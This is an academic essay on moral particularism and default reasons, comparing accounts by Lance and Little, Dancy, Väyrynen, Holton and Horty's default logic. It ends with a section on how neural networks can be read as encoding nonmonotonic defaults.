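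On Lance and Little's view, we should expect a card game like Bluffing to be an exception to the generalization that lying counts against an act, so part of Tsu's argument doesn't apply to them. Tsu uses the game as a counterexample to the claim that lying *always* counts against an act, and attributes that claim to them because one of their 2006 papers has a sentence about an "exceptionless connection" between lying and being wrong-making. Such a connection is a principle of Ross's kind. It contradicts their 2007 formula and what they say about Diplomacy, so the sentence probably describes a view they go on to reject.

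The laboratory is also less different from ordinary life than Tsu suggests. An egg in a laboratory still has a context, since someone has to fertilise it and keep it in clean water with enough oxygen at the right temperature. The biologist has replaced a context that harms the egg with one that suits it. The ethical counterpart is a lie told in plain circumstances, not a lie without a liar, which is impossible. One person sincerely asks another a question, means no harm by it, hasn't agreed to play a game, and gets a false answer. Ann's sale is close to this case.

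Tsu is still right that the egg differs from lying in one way, because biologists can study an egg's genes without first deciding which conditions are privileged, and the genes then explain why the egg develops in clean water. Lance and Little need a feature of lying that can be identified in the same independent way and that explains why lying is wrong in privileged conditions. The best candidate is probably trust. A lie normally works only because the hearer takes the speaker to be sincere, so the liar abuses the trust he relies on. This would explain both Ann's case and Diplomacy, where the players have told each other not to rely on that trust. The trouble is that the abuse of trust then explains the wrong, which makes "lying is wrong" a derived principle, much as it is for Ross.

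### Could any conditions be privileged?

Tsu's other objection is a dilemma about what privileged conditions are. If they are the conditions that reveal the nature of lying, Lance and Little must first show that lying has a nature. If they are simply the conditions in which lying is wrong, then "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" is trivial.

Lance and Little try to answer this objection by appealing to practical understanding, since people who grasp the concept of a match know when a match will light. Tsu replies that this knowledge doesn't settle which conditions are privileged. The people of Atlantis could regard the sea floor as privileged and the outback as the exception, yet strike matches in the same places as we do and waste no more of them. Similarly, someone could privilege the conditions in which lying is innocent, and then it would be false that lying is wrong in privileged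 conditions.

The best answer to this seems to be explanatory asymmetry. If the default were that matches don't light when struck, we would learn nothing from it about matches in particular, since the same is true of spoons and carrots, and it wouldn't explain why anyone makes matches. The choice of default would also affect what people do when they aren't striking matches. If someone from Atlantis bought a box in the outback and none of the matches lit, he would take it back to the shop, but he would have nothing to complain about if he thought of not lighting as the default.

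Tsu also relies on Lance and Little's remark that we mark some conditions as privileged however rare they are. This means that frequency doesn't decide which conditions are privileged, but not that we can choose whichever ones we like.

We can run the same test on lying by treating the innocent lies as the default. We would then have to explain what is wrong with Ann's lie by saying that the buyer had not agreed to let her deceive him. That is true, but it is a strange place to start, since most of us have never made such an agreement with anyone and don't need to mention it when we object to a lie. (McKeever and Ridge would resist this step, because they think that the absence of a defeater is itself an enabler.)

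The comparison with matches has a limit. We know what matches are for because people designed them, but nobody designed killing or lying. If the privileged conditions for killing are those in which things are morally in order, we need moral judgement to recognise them. The generalization isn't trivial, because it still rules out the view that killing is morally neutral in a peaceful street, but it has little force against someone who disagrees about the conditions. A car dealer who thinks of every sale as a kind of game, in which buyers have to look after themselves, could accept everything in Lance and Little's account and still count Ann's lie as an exception, like lies in Diplomacy. We would have to argue with him about whether a sale is like a game, and because the defeasible generalization wouldn't settle that argument, Tsu's charge of arbitrariness is partly right.

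### Pain and shoelace colour

Lance and Little wanted defeasible generalizations partly to solve a problem of particularists' own making. Little had written that any feature can matter morally in the right circumstances, even the colour of someone's shoelaces. A utilitarian could agree, since the colour might be a signal to a gunman. McKeever and Ridge therefore assume that she meant the stronger claim that the colour could *itself* be a reason. But if both pain and shoelace colour can count for an act, against it, or not at all, it is hard to see why pain should be more closely connected with wrongness than shoelace colour is. McKeever and Ridge call this flattening the moral landscape.

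Lance and Little raised the same worry, and they answer that pain counts against an act by default, while shoelace colour has no default valence. McKeever and Ridge agree that central considerations like pain differ importantly from marginal ones like shoelace colour, but they deny that explanatory asymmetry captures the difference.

They begin with the game Diplomacy. To understand why something is not a reason in one case, you generally need some idea of how it could be a reason in another. If the asymmetry were only this, it would hold for every reason that can lapse, including shoelace colour if that is ever a reason. They conclude that the asymmetry is interesting only when a feature switches between counting for and against an act, as pain does on the retributive view of punishment. Lying doesn't qualify, because they think it never counts in favour of an act. A poker player bluffs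 to win money, and deceiving someone is not one of her reasons.

They may be right about poker, but the conclusion seems too strong. The promise about the violin string lapses because the violinist has no more use for strings, which has nothing to do with the force that promises normally have. In Diplomacy, lying doesn't count because the players agree to set aside its normal force, releasing one another from a claim to honesty. So some lapses depend on the normal valence and others don't, and asymmetry isn't automatic even where the valence doesn't reverse.

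McKeever and Ridge have a better counterexample in sadistic pleasure. Pleasure is surely a central consideration, though particularists think its valence can reverse. A puritan who believes that pleasure never counts in favour of anything can still understand why sadistic pleasure counts against an act, because enjoying something is in a way endorsing it, and nobody should endorse suffering. She therefore understands the exception without accepting the supposed normal case. Lance and Little could reply that she doesn't really understand pleasure, but that would assume that pleasure has a default valence, which the asymmetry was supposed to show.

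The converse objection, that a marginal consideration might turn out to be asymmetric, is harder to assess. McKeever and Ridge see nothing to prevent this. They also complain, fairly, that particularists never give an example in which shoelace colour is itself a reason. Without one, we can't check whether we would understand shoelace colour as a reason by way of some other case.

A further objection concerns Lange's model of laws. Any reason, however eccentric, supports a reliable inference in *some* range of situations, because we can always pick the situations in which everything it needs is present. Lance and Little therefore have to explain why the range in which pain is bad matters morally. They can't exclude the exceptions from ethics, as a biogeographer can exclude a world without the Moon from biogeography. If they did, a utilitarian could dismiss every counterexample to utilitarianism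 in the same way. A morally competent person also has to understand lying in Diplomacy and pain in marathons, as well as ordinary lies and burns. The comparison with scientific laws therefore fails here, and Lance and Little have to rely on the asymmetry instead.

### Defaults as common knowledge

McKeever and Ridge propose a simpler account of defaults, which they think particularists could accept. On this account, a default reason is just one that people can take for granted in conversation. Suppose Sally's friends ask why Harry is upset, and she says that he ran into Helen. This is a good explanation if everyone knows that Harry and Helen recently had a bitter divorce. In the same way, "it would hurt her" is usually enough to explain why you shouldn't do something, because everyone knows that pain nearly always counts against an act, and knows that everyone else knows it.

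This makes defaults depend on local facts. The crab people would take for granted that pain counts in favour of an act, so that would be their default. McKeever and Ridge count this as an advantage, because they doubt that crab people would share our intuitions about pain.

But the crab people presumably admire their athletes for enduring pain, and it is hard to see why they would unless they thought people ordinarily have reason to avoid it. If so, even they understand the common case through the rare one. McKeever and Ridge could reply that the crab people need to know only that pain feels awful, which is a fact about psychology, not about reasons. Yet our reason to avoid pain is mostly that it feels awful, so it would be hard to know how it feels without knowing that we have reason to avoid it. Lance and Little seem to have the better account, at least of pain.

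### Can particularists manage without defaults?

A few particularists accept the charge. Alan Thomas, for example, says that the moral landscape is flat. Hicks (2014), in *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, argues instead that particularists don't have to say that shoelace colour could be a reason. Hicks describes a "minimal" particularism, on which there are no true moral principles because any true one would have to mention infinitely many facts. Those facts need not include every fact, just as the infinite list of even numbers doesn't include 7.

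Even if every feature can matter somehow, some features may not be able to matter directly. Hicks gives the case of Pat, who assaults a stranger in the false but justified belief that she is defending herself. She believes this partly because the stranger has a neo-Nazi tattoo. The pain she causes matters directly, while the tattoo matters only because of what it leads to. A particularist can say that shoelace colour only ever matters indirectly, like the tattoo. Utilitarians would agree, but Hicks sees no reason why particularists must disagree with them about everything.

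One might object that "shoelace colour never matters directly" is itself a moral generalization. Hicks accepts that it looks like one, but points out that minimal particularism would still make most traditional moral theories false, which is why particularism was interesting. This seems to answer the original charge against particularism. Lance and Little could use the same argument if they dropped Little's remark about shoelaces, and they would then no longer need defaults to distinguish pain from shoelace colour.

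Lance and Little might still need defaults to tell pain and pleasure apart. On Hicks's view, either can count as good or bad, and there is no deep difference between them in this respect, only a difference in the parts they play in human lives. Hicks quotes a comparison that Little once made with driving lessons. "Never slam on the brakes" is good advice for learners because our roads are crowded, but it would be bad advice in a *Mad Max* film. If "pain is bad" were advice of that sort, it would stop being good advice in the world of the crab people. The marathon example gives us some reason to think that "pain is bad" is more than advice of that sort, because we can make sense of the good pain in a marathon only by understanding pain as bad. The puritan example shows that we can't yet say the same of pleasure. Lance and Little would have to make their case one feature at a time, and so far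 they have made it well for pain and fairly well for lying.

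## Is a default more than a rule whose exceptions are left unsaid?

Dancy thinks that morality doesn't depend on principles, but he agrees that pain matters in a way that shoelace colour does not. He says that some reasons "arrive switched on", though circumstances can switch them off, while others need something to switch them on. He calls the first kind default reasons, and the fact that an act would hurt someone is one of them.

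McKeever and Ridge turn this metaphor into a definition, on which a default reason is a fact that needs no enabler to count for or against an act. A fact can therefore be a default reason against an act without being a default reason for one. Pain, for example, counts against an act without an enabler, but it counts in favour of running a marathon only because enduring it is part of the achievement. Dancy means this as a claim about pain itself, not about how often pain counts against an act or whether people expect it to.

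No reason satisfies the definition as it stands, because every reason for action requires that you be able to act. If you promised to meet a friend for coffee, your promise is a reason to go only if you are able to get there. That ability is an enabler, not part of the reason itself. McKeever and Ridge therefore set aside "global" enablers, which any reason requires, and count only "local" ones, which concern a particular kind of reason. A default reason is then one that needs no local enabler.

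### The equivalence argument

McKeever and Ridge think the repaired definition fails too, because "needs an enabler" and "can be defeated" come to the same thing. They ask us to suppose that exactly two facts could stop pain from counting against an act. One is that the pain is part of some excellence, as in the marathon, and the other is that it is part of a deserved punishment. We can state this in two ways:

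pain counts against an act unless it is part of an excellence or deserved

pain counts against an act provided that it is neither part of an excellence nor deserved

In the first statement, pain counts against an act by itself unless one of two defeaters is present. In the second, pain counts only with an enabler, the fact that it is neither part of an excellence nor deserved. Yet the two statements are true in exactly the same cases. The enabler can even help explain why the pain counts. A person who can't see why it does may be assuming that the victim deserved it, and she will understand once she learns that he didn't. Enablers can also be restated as defeaters, since if a reason needs some fact in order to count, the absence of that fact defeats it. A realistic list of defeaters would be much longer, but that would only make the enabler longer.

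It follows from Dancy's definition that every reason that can lapse needs a local enabler. He wanted to distinguish pain from shoelace colour among the reasons that can lapse, but his definition groups both with the ordinary context-dependent reasons.

One way to resist is to deny that the absence of a defeater explains anything. Väyrynen (2004) reports in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that Cullity thinks it is generally a mistake to infer that B's absence is part of the explanation of A from the fact that B would have prevented A. Väyrynen (2006) gives the example of a plant in *Moral Generalism*. Water, light and nutrition make the plant grow, and although frost would have killed it, the absence of frost is not part of what makes it grow.

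This is a good reason not to pack every condition into the reason, but it isn't enough to defend Dancy's view. McKeever and Ridge agree that the absence of a defeater is not part of the reason, and say only that the reason needs it, as the plant needs a winter without hard frost. Whether we mention the frost depends on what we expect, so a gardener in Siberia might mention it first, while one in Kent wouldn't mention it. Cullity accepts that explanations depend on "background expectations of normality", which brings his view of defaults close to McKeever and Ridge's view that defaults are whatever people can take for granted.

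### Turtles and the Nasty World

Cullity holds that a default reason is enough to give someone a reason in most circumstances, because most circumstances are uncomplicated. Väyrynen objects that the idea of a default implies nothing about how common the complications are. "Turtles live to a grand old age" is true although most turtles die in infancy, and "promises give reasons to keep them" could likewise be true even if most promises gave none.

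Väyrynen imagines a Nasty World, in which people are by nature or upbringing coercive, fraudulent and sadistic. Nearly every promise there results from manipulation and gives no reason to keep it. But if two people there made an honest promise, it would bind them as it binds us, so a promise is still a reason unless something undermines it. However, if all we know about someone in the Nasty World is that she promised to do something, we aren't entitled to presume that she has any reason to do it. He concludes that a promise can be a reason unless undermined even where we can't safely presume that it is one, and that whether we can depends on what the world happens to be like.

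Väyrynen also objects to the idea that a fact could be a reason by itself. In his view, it is a reason only because of some further value or ideal. For example, many egalitarians think that if some people are worse off than others, that is a reason to remove the inequality, but not if they are worse off through their own choice. They think this because they care about unfairness, and that kind of inequality isn't unfair. Similarly, if people had evolved to detect lies so well that lies deceived nobody, arguably lying would not count against an act even by default. Väyrynen suggests dropping the word "default" and speaking of defeasible reasons.

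Together, these arguments are fairly damaging to Dancy's version. They are less damaging to Lance and Little's, since Lance and Little never claimed that nothing further is needed to make lying wrong, and Väyrynen allows that his own view is compatible with an asymmetry in how we explain cases. But the arguments raise the suspicion that a default is just a rule with unstated exceptions, which we could in principle write in.

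### Three ways to allow for exceptions

Holton's "that's it" clause, which he sets out in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), is the most direct proposal for doing so. He wants principles that can appear in deductive arguments, and the difficulty is that an extra premise can never make a valid deductive argument invalid. "This is a killing" seems to lead to "you shouldn't do it", yet if we add "and it is in self-defence", the conclusion no longer follows. Holton therefore writes the argument like this:

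1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

If the killing is in self-defence, premise 3 is false, so the argument is still valid but proves nothing. Holton can then say that every true moral verdict follows from some true principle, although no finite set of principles yields every such verdict. He compares this with arithmetic. Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms proves every arithmetical truth, but we don't conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary.

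The "that's it" clause causes a technical problem. An example is the absurd principle "if something is a killing, and that's it, you *should* do it". To refute it, we need a killing for which "that's it" is true and which you shouldn't carry out. But we can take the correct principle about killing, add the idle condition that grass is green, and use the result to supersede any argument that contains the absurd principle. "That's it" is then never true in such an argument, so nothing refutes the absurd principle. Holton answers that a principle with an idle condition is not a moral principle, though he admits that the details of this answer are not obvious. More importantly for our purposes, "that's it" doesn't help anyone recognise an exception. Someone who didn't know that self-defence matters could accept premise 2 and still get the case wrong.

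Väyrynen's hedged principles are meant to provide that help. They start from the thought that if a fact is a moral reason, something must explain why it is one, and he calls this its basis. A hedged principle mentions the basis without saying what it is. For a feature F, such as being promised, and a moral property M, such as being right as far as it goes, the principle is that, necessarily,

if an act has F, it is M because it has F, provided that it stands in the designated relation for F and M.

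The designated relation is whatever connects acts of that kind with the value that makes F matter. For promises, it might be that keeping them sustains a useful practice, or that it respects the expectations the promiser has created. Suppose Mark uses subtle emotional manipulation to make Hannah promise never to badmouth him, however he treats her. Keeping this promise would do nothing for the useful practice, and she doesn't owe it to Mark to meet an expectation he created in this way, so the promise gives her no reason to keep it. The same basis explains why promises normally bind us and why this one doesn't, without a list of exceptions. If lying matters morally because it abuses trust, this basis is present in Ann's lie but not in Carla's bluff.

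Väyrynen's proposal explains exceptions best of the three, but the principle as stated is nearly empty. Utilitarians and their opponents can both accept the hedged principle about promises while disagreeing about which promises it covers, because they disagree about the designated relation. A person who knows only the principle doesn't know when to apply it. Lance and Little have the same problem with their privileged conditions, but Väyrynen at least tells us what sort of thing to look for.

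Thakral treats "lying is wrong" as a generic and leaves the principle as it is. He stresses that a generic carries no information about how many cases fit it. "Tigers have stripes" doesn't tell us how many tigers have stripes, and "lying is wrong" doesn't tell us how many lies are wrong. "Frogs jump, and Kermit is a frog, so Kermit jumps" sounds reasonable, but "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, and Buzzy is a mosquito, so Buzzy carries it" does not, although it has the same form. Thakral infers that any support for the conclusion about Kermit comes from what we know about how many frogs jump, and that "lying is wrong" doesn't by itself support a verdict on a particular lie. He still thinks that moral generics can explain why an act is wrong and are useful for teaching children.

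Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, warn that people easily mistake a generic for a universal claim. In an experiment they describe, adults judged false universals such as "all tigers have stripes" to be true 78% of the time. They accepted universals like "all lions have manes" 51% of the time, though fewer than half of all lions have manes and most participants knew that not all do. In a follow-up, on 40% of trials, participants accepted a universal like the one about lions and then said that only one sex has the feature. When the question about the sexes came first, the figure fell to 19%.

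Lerner and Leslie think the same thing happens with "lying is always wrong", which appeals to people because "lying is wrong" is true. If so, a philosopher shouldn't defend the universal principle against a clear counterexample just because the principle seems obvious. Extending the argument from claims about lions to claims about lying is plausible but less secure than the rest of their argument. They support it partly with their own judgements about a few example sentences, and partly with a study in which people moved more readily from a moral judgement about their own act to a rule for everyone than they did from a practical judgement. Neither directly tests whether people confuse the two sentences about lying. Still, their argument gives us a reason to be cautious about what people say, since someone who sincerely says that lying is always wrong may hold only a default.

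### A logic of defaults

The philosopher John Horty changes the logic instead of the principle. He builds on work by Raymond Reiter, who, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains in its review of *Reasons as Defaults*, extended ordinary logic with "default rules". In the standard example, we learn that Tweety is a bird and conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion but keep the rule that birds fly. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Holton needed "that's it" because deductive reasoning doesn't allow new information to remove a conclusion.

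A theory of Horty's kind consists of a set of facts, a set of defaults of the form A → B, and a priority order that makes some defaults stronger than others. A *scenario* is a set of defaults that someone might accept. To test a scenario, we see what follows by ordinary logic from the facts and the conclusions of its defaults.

| Status of a default | Condition |
|---|---|
| Triggered | Its premise follows, and the default is not excluded |
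| Conflicted | The opposite of its conclusion follows |
| Defeated | A stronger triggered default has the opposite conclusion |
| Excluded | It follows that the default is out of play |

A scenario is *stable* if it contains exactly those defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. We may conclude whatever follows from a stable scenario. (Horty adds a condition to rule out defaults that support themselves in a circle, but it makes no difference here.)

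For the three lies, we need three defaults:

- d1: the act is a lie → it is wrong
- d2: the act saves a life → it is not wrong
- d3: the act is a move in a bluffing game → d1 is out of play

We also rank d2 above d1.

In Ann's case, the only relevant fact is that she lies. This triggers d1 and nothing opposes it, so her lie is wrong.

In Ben's case, the facts trigger both d1 and d2. The scenario containing only d1 isn't stable, because d1 is defeated by d2, which is stronger and has the opposite conclusion. The scenario containing only d2 is stable, so Ben's lie is not wrong. Without the ranking, both scenarios would be stable, and the logic would give two incompatible answers. Horty's example of such a conflict is Nixon, who was both a Quaker, and so by default a pacifist, and a Republican, and so by default not one.

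In Carla's case, the game triggers d3, which removes d1 from consideration. The only stable scenario contains just d3, which yields no conclusion about wrongness. To conclude that her bluff is permissible, we have to add that an act is permissible if nothing shows it to be wrong.

Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered defaults. The fact that Ben is lying is therefore still a reason against what he does, though a stronger reason outweighs it. The fact that Carla is lying is not a reason, because the default is undercut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* has an example of undercutting much like Dancy's drug: once we learn that all the light around us is red, we can't presume that what looks red is red.

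A default that excludes another can itself be excluded. Suppose someone forced the other players at gunpoint to join Carla's game. We can add a default that excludes d3 if the players did not join freely. Then d1 applies again, and her lie is wrong again.

Horty uses his logic against Dancy's argument from holism to particularism. As holists say, lying is a reason in Ann's case but not in Carla's, yet the same fixed set of defaults gives both results.

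### What the logic adds and what it leaves out

We can return to the equivalence argument by comparing d1 with a strict rule that states its exceptions: "a lie is wrong if it doesn't save a life and isn't a move in a bluffing game". If we know all the facts of a case, both give the same answer about whether the lie is wrong. But if we hear only that Dan lied, the default lets us conclude that he did wrong, though we may have to take this back later. The strict rule doesn't let us conclude this until we have ruled out a rescue and a game. McKeever and Ridge are right that an enabler is just the absence of defeaters, but the strict rule requires us to establish that absence, while the default lets us assume it.

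A default is more than a rule with unstated exceptions when we use it to reason from incomplete information, which is usually all we have. It need not be more than that if we only want to know when lying counts against an act. McKeever and Ridge could accept this, since it is close to their own account of defaults. Thakral would object that we aren't entitled to the conclusion about Dan, because we can't tell from "lying is wrong" how many lies are wrong. That seems right if the generic is all we know, and in a Nasty World the presumption might be foolish. But in our world we know a good deal more about lies, and this knowledge can make the presumption reasonable.

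The logic depends on moral judgments made by whoever writes the defaults. We ranked d2 above d1 because we already thought that saving a life matters more than honesty. Horty allows further defaults to settle the ranking, but someone has to write those too. The logic also doesn't explain why a bluffing game excludes d1 but a used-car sale doesn't.

We could even start from the opposite default, that lies are not wrong, and add a stronger default that an act is wrong if it deceives someone who hasn't agreed to be deceived. With saving a life ranked highest, this theory also implies that Ann acted wrongly and that Ben and Carla didn't. But if we know only that Dan lied, we would now conclude that he did nothing wrong. The logic works equally well with either theory, so we can't use it to answer Tsu's charge that the choice of default is arbitrary. For that we need something like Lance and Little's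 asymmetry or Väyrynen's basis.

### Four marks of a default

None of these philosophers offers a test for finding defaults in any given system, but we can draw four marks of a default from their accounts. A system here is anything that judges cases, such as a person, a committee or a machine.

The first mark of a default is that it does not merely follow frequency, as Lance and Little's fish eggs example and Väyrynen's turtles example suggest. A system that treats lying as wrong only because most of the lies it has encountered were wrong will stop doing so after encountering enough innocent bluffs in card games, whereas a system with a default can still treat an ordinary lie as wrong. Frequency may reasonably affect how confident a system is when it knows little about a case, as the Nasty World example shows, but it shouldn't by itself decide which case is normal.

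The second is that a default can be undercut as well as outweighed, as both Dancy's switches and Horty's exclusions require. An outweighing consideration defeats any lighter one, while an undercutter defeats only a particular target. We often can't tell which is at work from verdicts on single cases, but we sometimes can by combining cases. Suppose Carla also steals a few coins from another player during the game. If the fun of the game merely outweighed her lie, it should also outweigh a theft that is about as wrong, and the theft would be permissible. But the game excuses only the bluff. Saving a life, by contrast, can justify both lying to a killer and taking a stranger's bicycle to fetch a doctor.

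The third mark is that the exception depends on the normal case, not the other way around. This is Lance and Little's asymmetry, and Horty's defaults show how a mechanism could implement it. The default for bluffing games, d3, refers to d1, but d1 doesn't refer to d3. If we delete d3, the system still yields the verdict that Ann did wrong, but if we delete d1, d3 has no effect. The strict rule with its exceptions written in lacks this structure but gives the same verdicts when all the facts are known, so we may have to look at how a system works to find this mark. It is also the most disputed of the four. McKeever and Ridge's example of the puritan suggests that some important moral considerations, such as pleasure, lack it.

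The fourth is that a system with a default handles exceptions it has never encountered. Horty's logic doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one actor tells another on stage that the king is dead. This is not a move in a bluffing game, so d3 doesn't apply, and if we describe the line as a lie, d1 implies that it is wrong. Someone who had never been to a theatre could still see that the actor abuses nobody's trust, because she understands what is wrong with ordinary lies. Väyrynen would say she has grasped the basis of the principle, while Lance and Little would say she has a practical skill. In either case, she must also be able to reject bad excuses she hasn't heard before, such as the car dealer's claim that selling is a kind of game.

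## Can a neural network hold a default, and learn one that is not the most frequent case?

Horty writes defaults as sentences, whereas a neural network contains only numbers. Since about 1990, logicians have shown that we can interpret several kinds of network as drawing default conclusions. A network for Tweety, the bird that turns out to be a penguin, needs only three units.

The units are "bird", "penguin" and "flies", and each is either on (1) or off (0). "Bird" connects to "flies" with weight +1, and "penguin" connects to "flies" with weight −2. The "flies" unit turns on if the sum of its weighted inputs is above zero.

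| Units we switch on | Sum reaching "flies" | State of "flies" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | On |
| Bird and penguin | 1 − 2 = −1 | Off |
| None | 0 | Off |

Activating "penguin" removes the conclusion "flies", so the network is nonmonotonic. The weights don't change, so the next bird will activate "flies" as before.

### Inference as settling down

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, gave a general definition of such inferences. In their networks, connections can run in both directions, so activity may circulate before it settles. A state is a list of activity levels between 0 and 1, one for each neuron. A piece of information, which they call a schema, is also such a list, and a state contains the schema if every neuron is at least as active as the schema requires.

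To find out what follows from a schema α, we keep each neuron's activity at or above its level in α and let the network settle. If the final state contains another schema β, then β follows from α by default. We have to hold the input in place because otherwise the network sometimes loses part of it.

This definition requires the activity to settle. To show that it does, Balkenius and Gärdenfors rely on a theorem by Cohen and Grossberg, which covers many of the networks in use at the time, provided that the connection between any two neurons is equally strong in both directions. Activity in our three units settles without this condition, because it flows only one way.

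Some logical rules follow directly from the definition. For example, if two schemas each follow from α, so does their conjunction. Cumulativity is more demanding. It requires that adding a conclusion to the premises not change the other conclusions. If we infer from "it is a bird" both that it has wings and that it flies, we should also infer from "it is a bird with wings" that it flies.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors did not prove that their networks obey this rule, and they found one that breaks it. In that network, neurons 1 and 4 excite each other. Neuron 1 also excites neuron 2 with weight 1, neuron 4 excites neuron 3 with weight 3, and neurons 2 and 3 inhibit each other with weight −10. If we switch on neuron 1, it excites neurons 2 and 4 directly, but neuron 3 is excited only after neuron 4 becomes active. By then neuron 2 is inhibiting neuron 3 so strongly that the excitation from neuron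 4 has no effect. If we switch on neuron 4 instead, neuron 3 ends up active and neuron 2 does not. Neurons 1 and 4 end up active in both cases, but the network's conclusion depends on which of them was active first.

The trouble comes from adding up the inputs. Balkenius and Gärdenfors also simulated "shunting" networks, in which excitation has less effect on a neuron near its maximum and inhibition has less effect on one near its minimum. With shunting, the same four neurons settled at 1.00, 0.12, 0.71 and 1.00 whether the input was neuron 1 or neuron 4. All the shunting networks they simulated satisfied cumulativity, which is good evidence, but not proof, that shunting networks do so in general.

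### Blocking a connection

Our three-unit network has a different fault. Suppose we add a unit for "aboard an aeroplane", with a connection of weight +1 to "flies". A cat aboard an aeroplane gives a sum of 1, so "flies" turns on. A penguin aboard gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so "flies" stays off, even though the penguin is in the air too. Being a penguin should cancel only the support from being a bird, but the penguin unit's weight of −2 also cancels the support from being aboard an aeroplane.

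Hannes Leitgeb's inhibition nets avoid this. They have no weights, and every node is either on or off. An excitatory connection runs from one node to another, while an inhibitory connection runs from a node to another *connection*, which it blocks without affecting the node at the end. Leitgeb, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, gives an example with four nodes (and a fifth that is always on and makes no difference here). Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. Patterns of nodes represent the propositions:

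- bird: node 1
- flies: nodes 1 and 2
- has wings: nodes 1 and 3
- penguin: nodes 1 and 4

If we switch on the pattern for "bird", nodes 1, 2 and 3 become active, so the network represents the bird as flying and having wings. If we switch on the pattern for "penguin", nodes 1, 3 and 4 become active, so the network represents the penguin as having wings but not flying.

Node 4 works like Horty's default d3, which excludes the default about lying when people are playing a bluffing game. If we delete the connection from node 1 to node 2, node 4 has nothing left to block. The exception therefore depends on the normal case, and this dependence was one of the four marks of a default. The weighted network lacks this mark. If we delete its connection from "bird" to "flies", "penguin" still cancels the effect of the aeroplane.

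Networks with ordinary weights can achieve the same result with a hidden unit, as the gated network for lying did. Let

h = max(0, bird − penguin), flies = h + aeroplane

The penguin aboard the aeroplane now gives 0 + 1 = 1, and "flies" turns on.

Leitgeb's theorems concern conditionals of the form "normal As are Bs". Such a conditional is true in a net if switching on exactly the pattern for A leads to a stable state that contains the pattern for B. In 2001, he proved that the conditionals true in any finite net without cycles obey the rules of CL, a known logic of defaults that includes cumulativity. He also proved that for any consistent set of conditionals closed under those rules, there is such a net in which exactly those conditionals are true. The sequel proves similar results for four other logics, each with its own class of nets. One of these logics, P, adds a rule that Balkenius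 and Gärdenfors's networks can break: if ravens normally fly and robins normally fly, then anything that is a raven or a robin normally flies.

The theorems need assumptions about how patterns represent propositions. The pattern for "A and B" must combine the patterns for A and B, which is natural if each node detects a feature. The result for P also needs assumptions about "or" and "not", and Leitgeb admits that he introduced these mainly to make the proof work. He also treats the connections as fixed. His proofs show how to build a net for any consistent set of defaults, but they give no reason to expect that training would produce one.

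### Reading defaults off the weights

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, start with a network that someone has already trained. They treat each unit as a concept, and the unit's activity for a given input as the degree to which the input falls under that concept. For every connection from a unit j to a unit k, with weight w, they write down a default:

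typical k's are j's, with weight w

Each default reverses the direction of its connection. The connection from "bird" to "flies" gives the default "typical fliers are birds, +1", and the connection from "penguin" to "flies" gives "typical fliers are penguins, −2".

To work out how typical an input x is of concept k, we add up the weights of these defaults, each multiplied by the degree to which x satisfies it:

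W(x) = Σ w × (activity of unit j for x)

This is the sum that unit k receives. The unit's activity is φ(W(x)), where the activation function φ turns the sum into an output. If φ always increases and its values are above 0 and at most 1, an input with a higher score always produces more activity in unit k, so ranking the inputs by how typical they are gives the same order as ranking them by activity. This is the main theorem, and its proof is short. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also prove a weaker version for activation functions that never decrease but can stay flat.

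Suppose we give "flies" a common activation function, φ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A robin then scores 0.73 and a penguin 0.27, so the robin is the more typical flier. A cat is neither a bird nor a penguin, so it scores 0.50, and the network ranks it as a more typical flier than the penguin.

The default we wanted, that birds typically fly, is harder to get. On this account, the typical birds are the inputs that activate the "bird" unit most. Robins and penguins both give it an activity of 1, so both are typical, and "typical birds fly" is true only to degree 0.27, the penguin's score. But on Balkenius and Gärdenfors's definition, these three units do support the inference from "bird" to "flies". So whether a network holds a particular default depends partly on which method we use to interpret it.

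Giordano and Theseider Dupré's method works best for networks that recognise categories by their features. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022), they illustrate it with defaults they wrote themselves.

| Default | Weight |
|---|---|
| Typical birds fly | +20 |
| Typical birds have wings | +50 |
| Typical birds have feathers | +50 |
| Typical penguins are birds | +100 |
| Typical penguins fly | −70 |
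| Typical penguins are black | +50 |

Reddy is red, has wings and feathers, and flies. He scores 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 as a bird and 100 − 70 = 30 as a penguin. Opus has wings and feathers but doesn't fly, and he is black to degree 0.8. He scores 100 as a bird, but if we count him as a bird to degree 0.8, he scores 80 + 40 = 120 as a penguin. These results are sensible. In a network with these defaults, the connections would run from features such as wings to the category "bird".

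A network that classifies acts as wrong has the same structure, since features such as lying feed into the output "wrong". We would read its weights as encoding the default that wrong acts are typically lies. Ross, Lance and Little all made claims in the other direction, from lying to wrongness.

### Is the description informative?

Giordano and Theseider Dupré's theorem holds however the network got its weights, so even a network with random weights corresponds to a set of weighted defaults. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, has a similar result for networks whose connections are equally strong in both directions. He shows that "penalty logic", in which assumptions carry penalties, can describe every such network, and that every sentence of the logic translates into one. So if we know only that a network can be described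 as a set of defaults, we know almost nothing about which defaults they are.

A claim about a particular network's defaults can be informative if it could have been false. The 2022 paper makes such a claim about a small network that had learned to classify imaginary robots from features such as jacket colour and the shapes of their heads and bodies. The correct rule was that a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. Giordano and Theseider Dupré rounded the activity of each unit to a few possible values and had a program check whether the typical members of the network's output class satisfied the rule. The program confirmed in less than ten seconds that they did. The same method can test narrower rules, such as one that leaves out the red jacket, to see whether the network has learned one of those instead.

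This network classified every robot correctly, so the result wasn't surprising, and Giordano and Theseider Dupré present it only as a proof of concept. But a network with random weights would almost certainly fail the test, even though it can also be described in terms of defaults.

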